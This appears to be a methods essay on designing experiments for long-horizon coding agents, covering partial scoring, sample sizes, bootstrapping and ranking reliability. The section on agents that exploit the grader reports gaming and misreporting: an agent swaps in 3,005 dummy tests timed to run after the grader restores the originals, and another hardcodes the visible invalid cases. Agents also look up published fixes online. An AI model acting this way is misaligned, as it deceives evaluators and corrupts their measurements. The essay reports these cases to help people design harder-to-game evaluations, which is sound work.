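Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench's grader scores each part of a task from 0 to 1 and takes a weighted average. Of 782 runs, 50 earned at least 95% of the credit and 241 earned less than 5%. The other 491, almost two-thirds, made measurable progress that a pass-or-fail score would hide. Ten of the 17 models solved no task perfectly, yet their average credit differed.

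A partial score measures the share of tests passed, which can differ from the share of features that work. One fault in how gittype printed error messages caused dozens of test failures. An experimenter should therefore report the average score, the number of complete solutions and the scores for separate groups of features. If notes help an agent pass many nearly identical tests, the grouped scores will show how narrow the gain is.

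### Agents that exploit the grader

An agent with ten hours has time to study how the experimenter will grade it. In SWE-Marathon, attempts to cheat also used only 5–45% as many tokens as honest runs on the same task. A language model audited all 1,300 runs and found attempts to exploit the grader or environment in 13.8% of them. In 132 runs (10.2% of the total), the agent submitted work that contained the exploit.

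One agent gave up on rewriting Kubernetes and wrote a build script that replaced the real tests with 3,005 dummy ones. A pass required at least 3,000 successful tests, and the script was timed to run after the grader had restored the originals. Another agent, which had to write a program that rejects invalid code files, wrote one that recognized the invalid examples in the visible test suite.

None of the 132 exploits earned a passing score. The grader for the Kubernetes task checked the tests and tools for tampering, and the other grader rebuilt its test program from the official specification. The audit could miss a method that left no trace, so the 13.8% exploit rate is a lower bound. The rate depends on the model. GPT-5.5 submitted exploits in 26% of its runs and Opus 4.7 in 0.5%. Desai reported that in 100 later runs of GLM-5.2, 3% looked for shortcuts and none submitted an exploit.

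The scaffold may also affect how often an agent tries to exploit the grader. GPT-5.5 analyzed a set of failed runs, including some of its own. Among these, attempts to exploit the grader accounted for 57% of its own failures in Terminus 2 and 24% in Codex. If an arm with persistent notes encourages such attempts, it may score lower even though its memory works well. The experimenter should score exploits as zero in every arm and report how often agents in each arm tried them. The zero has to apply to partial scores too, because a SWE-Marathon run that fails an anti-cheating check can still pass many ordinary tests.

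Hidden tests make it harder for an agent to score well with a program that handles only the known cases. SWE-Marathon gives agents visible tests for most tasks but scores the work with stricter hidden ones. Hidden tests also catch honest mistakes. On one task, the test program of an agent that was not cheating recorded 34,212 passes and no failures, but it had accepted invalid cases that the official tests rejected.

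An agent can still look up the answer. In evaluations by the US standards agency NIST, agents had web access so that they could install software packages, and some used it to find newer versions of the code that already contained the fix. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, audited 731 runs of Opus 4.8 on problems from public repositories. The agent found the published fix online in 57% of the runs and in the repository's history in another 9%.

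Newer models may also detect tests more often. When Snorkel AI (2026) ran its Senior SWE-Bench, Claude Fable 5 showed signs of detecting that it was in a benchmark 49% of the time, compared with 17% for Opus 4.8. These signs often appeared alongside searches for leaked solutions.

Blocking the internet is more reliable than detecting lookups afterwards. When Yang and colleagues allowed web access on ProgramBench, nine AI judges disagreed on 40–57% of tasks for the three stronger models about whether the agent had cheated. But blocking the network is not enough, since every exploit the SWE-Marathon audit found ran entirely on the agent's own machine. The experimenter also has to keep answers and grading files off that machine and audit a sample of runs from each arm. The reviewer should not know whether a run passed, as in Cursor's audit, or which arm it came from, if that can be hidden in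 the record.

The graders also need an audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. If no solution can pass those tasks, a gain of 10 points on the remaining tasks appears as a gain of 7 overall. Broken tasks can make a useful scaffold look ineffective, even when both arms run the same tasks.

### Keeping answers out of the notes

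Persistence can also cause leaks, because an agent may find a loophole in one task and write it down for the next session. The agents in Froger and colleagues' excluded pilot similarly remembered where to find the official solutions.

In a test of persistence within one task, notes should survive the breaks in a run but never pass to another run, even a repeat of the same task. If a second run inherits notes from the first, the agent starts with answers it had to discover the first time, and the two runs are no longer independent measurements. Every run, not only a restart, therefore needs to start with a clean home directory.

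An experiment on learning between tasks has to let the agent carry some information from one task to another. The agent can write notes on one set of tasks and use them on a second set that shares no solutions with the first. When tasks come from one repository, their order matters. Froger and colleagues ordered theirs by the project's history. In reverse order, an agent could have seen the official fix for an issue in a later version of the code before it received that issue.

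### How many tasks and how many runs

Suppose an experimenter runs n tasks r times in each of two arms and averages the difference. Let s_t be the standard deviation of the true effect between tasks, and s_e² the variance between repeated runs of one task in one arm. Averaging r runs reduces the run-to-run variance to s_e²/r, and the difference between two arms contains this noise twice. Averaging over n tasks then gives

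variance of the difference = s_t²/n + 2s_e²/(n r).

The first term shrinks only with more tasks, and it can be large even when the average effect is small. For example, Snorkel AI (2026) compared models rather than scaffolds and found that three models each solved 33 tasks but had only 13 in common.

With s_t = 0.2 and s_e² = 0.2, the formula gives a variance of 0.002 + 0.004 = 0.006 for 20 tasks with five runs each. The standard error is the square root of that, 0.077, so the 95% interval is about ±15 percentage points (1.96 × 0.077). If a persistent scaffold raised success from 25% to 35% in such an experiment, the result would be inconclusive.

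A run-to-run variance of 0.2 is pessimistic for many pass-or-fail benchmarks. If an agent solves a task with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p) and two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so the variance is half the disagreement rate. Liu and Han's 13% disagreement implies a variance of about 0.065, though longer tasks may be less predictable.

| Design | 95% interval if s_e² = 0.2 | 95% interval if s_e² = 0.065 |
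|---|---|---|
| 20 tasks, 5 runs per arm | ±15 points | ±11 points |
| 50 tasks, 2 runs per arm | ±14 points | ±9 points |
| 100 tasks, 1 run per arm | ±13 points | ±8 points |
| 20 tasks, unlimited runs | ±9 points | ±9 points |

The first three designs each need 100 runs per arm. At the earlier estimate of $130 to $180 for a ten-hour run, each design would cost $26,000 to $36,000 for two arms. Spreading the same number of runs over more tasks always gives a narrower interval. But good long tasks take a lot of work to build, and with only one run per task in each arm, the experimenter can't tell whether the effect varies between tasks or the runs are noisy. Running each of 50 tasks twice per arm is a reasonable compromise.

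None of these designs can detect the 3-point difference used in the earlier protocol. With s_e² = 0.2 and one run per arm, detecting it would take nearly 1,900 tasks. Partial scores usually vary less, which can bring the number of tasks down to a practical level. For example, if the standard deviation were 6 points for the effect between tasks and 5 points between repeated runs, 20 tasks with five runs would give an interval of ±3 points. Both standard deviations are invented, so an experimenter should estimate them from a pilot before choosing the sample size.

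### Pairing and grouping the results

The formula assumes that both arms attempt the same tasks. For each task, the experimenter averages the runs in each arm and analyzes the difference between the two averages, so difficulty shared by both arms adds nothing to the error. If each arm had its own 20 tasks, and difficulty varied between tasks with a standard deviation of 30 points, the ±15 interval would grow to about ±24.

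Repeated runs of one task are not independent evidence about other tasks. Desai and colleagues calculate their error bars from the total number of runs, which gives a standard error of 4.4 points for a score of 26% in 100 runs. For predicting scores on new tasks, this would be right only if all tasks were equally hard. If each of the 20 tasks always passed or always failed, the 100 runs would contain only 20 separate results, and the standard error would be 9.8 points. The true standard error lies between these two values. Epoch AI notes that the whole suite of DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, is run four times and reported with a run-to-run interval. This interval shows how much the score would change on the same tasks, not on new ones.

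A bootstrap by task avoids this mistake. It draws 20 tasks at random from the original 20, allowing repeats and keeping all runs of a task together, then averages the tasks' differences. It does this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the averages form the interval.

When tasks share a repository or a session, resampling has to keep the whole group together. Froger and colleagues resampled entire series of tasks for this reason. Their 420 SWE-Bench Pro tasks came from 11 repositories, averaging 38 tasks each. If the effects on two tasks in the same repository had a correlation of 0.1, the 420 tasks would contain about as much information as 90 independent ones. With only 11 groups, even a bootstrap by group tends to give intervals that are too narrow, so adding repositories would be more useful than adding issues from the same ones.

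### Success on average and success every time

Two scaffolds with the same average success rate can differ greatly in reliability. Suppose one always solves the same 60% of tasks, while the other has a 60% chance of solving any task on each run. With three runs per task, the first solves 60% of tasks in all three runs and the second only 22%. The second solves 94% at least once, which is useful if a developer can check several attempts and keep the best.

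Average success is usually the best main measure, because it uses every run and its expected value doesn't depend on the number of runs. Success in every run matters more to a company that will run the agent once and rely on the result. For this measure, both scaffolds need the same number of runs, since even a good agent is more likely to fail at least once in five attempts than in three. FrontierSWE similarly shows how much graded scores vary by reporting the best and worst of five runs beside the average.

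### What more tasks can't fix

Hardy, Azam and colleagues analyzed 30,859 runs from 22 benchmarks in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (October 2026) to study which conclusions agent benchmarks can support. They divided the variation in success among models, tasks, scaffolds and their combinations, then used the results to calculate reliability, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how well a ranking would hold up under new conditions.

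Rankings of complete systems, each a fixed pair of model and scaffold, were very reliable, at 0.935 to 0.994. Rankings of the underlying models were less reliable, at 0.148 to 0.841, because a model's position often depended on its scaffold. The estimated agreement between two scaffolds ranking the same models on the same tasks ranged from 0.151 on one benchmark to 0.852 on another, so a ranking from one scaffold may not hold for another.

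More tasks would hardly help. In simplified form, the reliability of a model ranking is

M / (M + T/n + S/k + e/(n k)),

where n is the number of tasks and k the number of scaffolds. M is the variance of lasting differences between models. T and S measure how much the models' relative strength changes with the task and with the scaffold, and e is the remaining variation. Adding tasks shrinks T/n and e/(n k) but leaves S/k untouched.

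Suppose M and S are both 1, T is 2 and e is 3.3. With 50 tasks and two scaffolds, reliability is 0.64, and unlimited tasks would raise it only to 0.67. Using 25 tasks and four scaffolds takes the same number of runs and gives 0.73. For the real data, Hardy and colleagues calculated that an infinite number of similar tasks would raise reliability by at most 0.097. Spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks raised the projected reliability of a general ranking much more, from 0.44 to 0.75.

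Some of these estimates rest on little data. For the small version of SWE-bench Verified, the researchers had 24 models but only 26 combinations of model and scaffold. At most two models can have run in both scaffolds, so the statistical model had to infer most of the comparison. Most of the nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard also had only two scaffolds, too few to represent scaffolds in general.

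The same limit applies to claims about persistence. An experiment with one model can measure how notes affect that model. Adding tasks makes the estimate more precise but can't show whether notes help other models. In *No Reset*, persistent sessions changed the average scores of three models by −1.7, −0.3 and −5.9 points. Even if those figures were exact, the variation between the three models would leave a 95% interval of about ±7 points for the average effect on similar models. Narrowing that interval would require testing more models.
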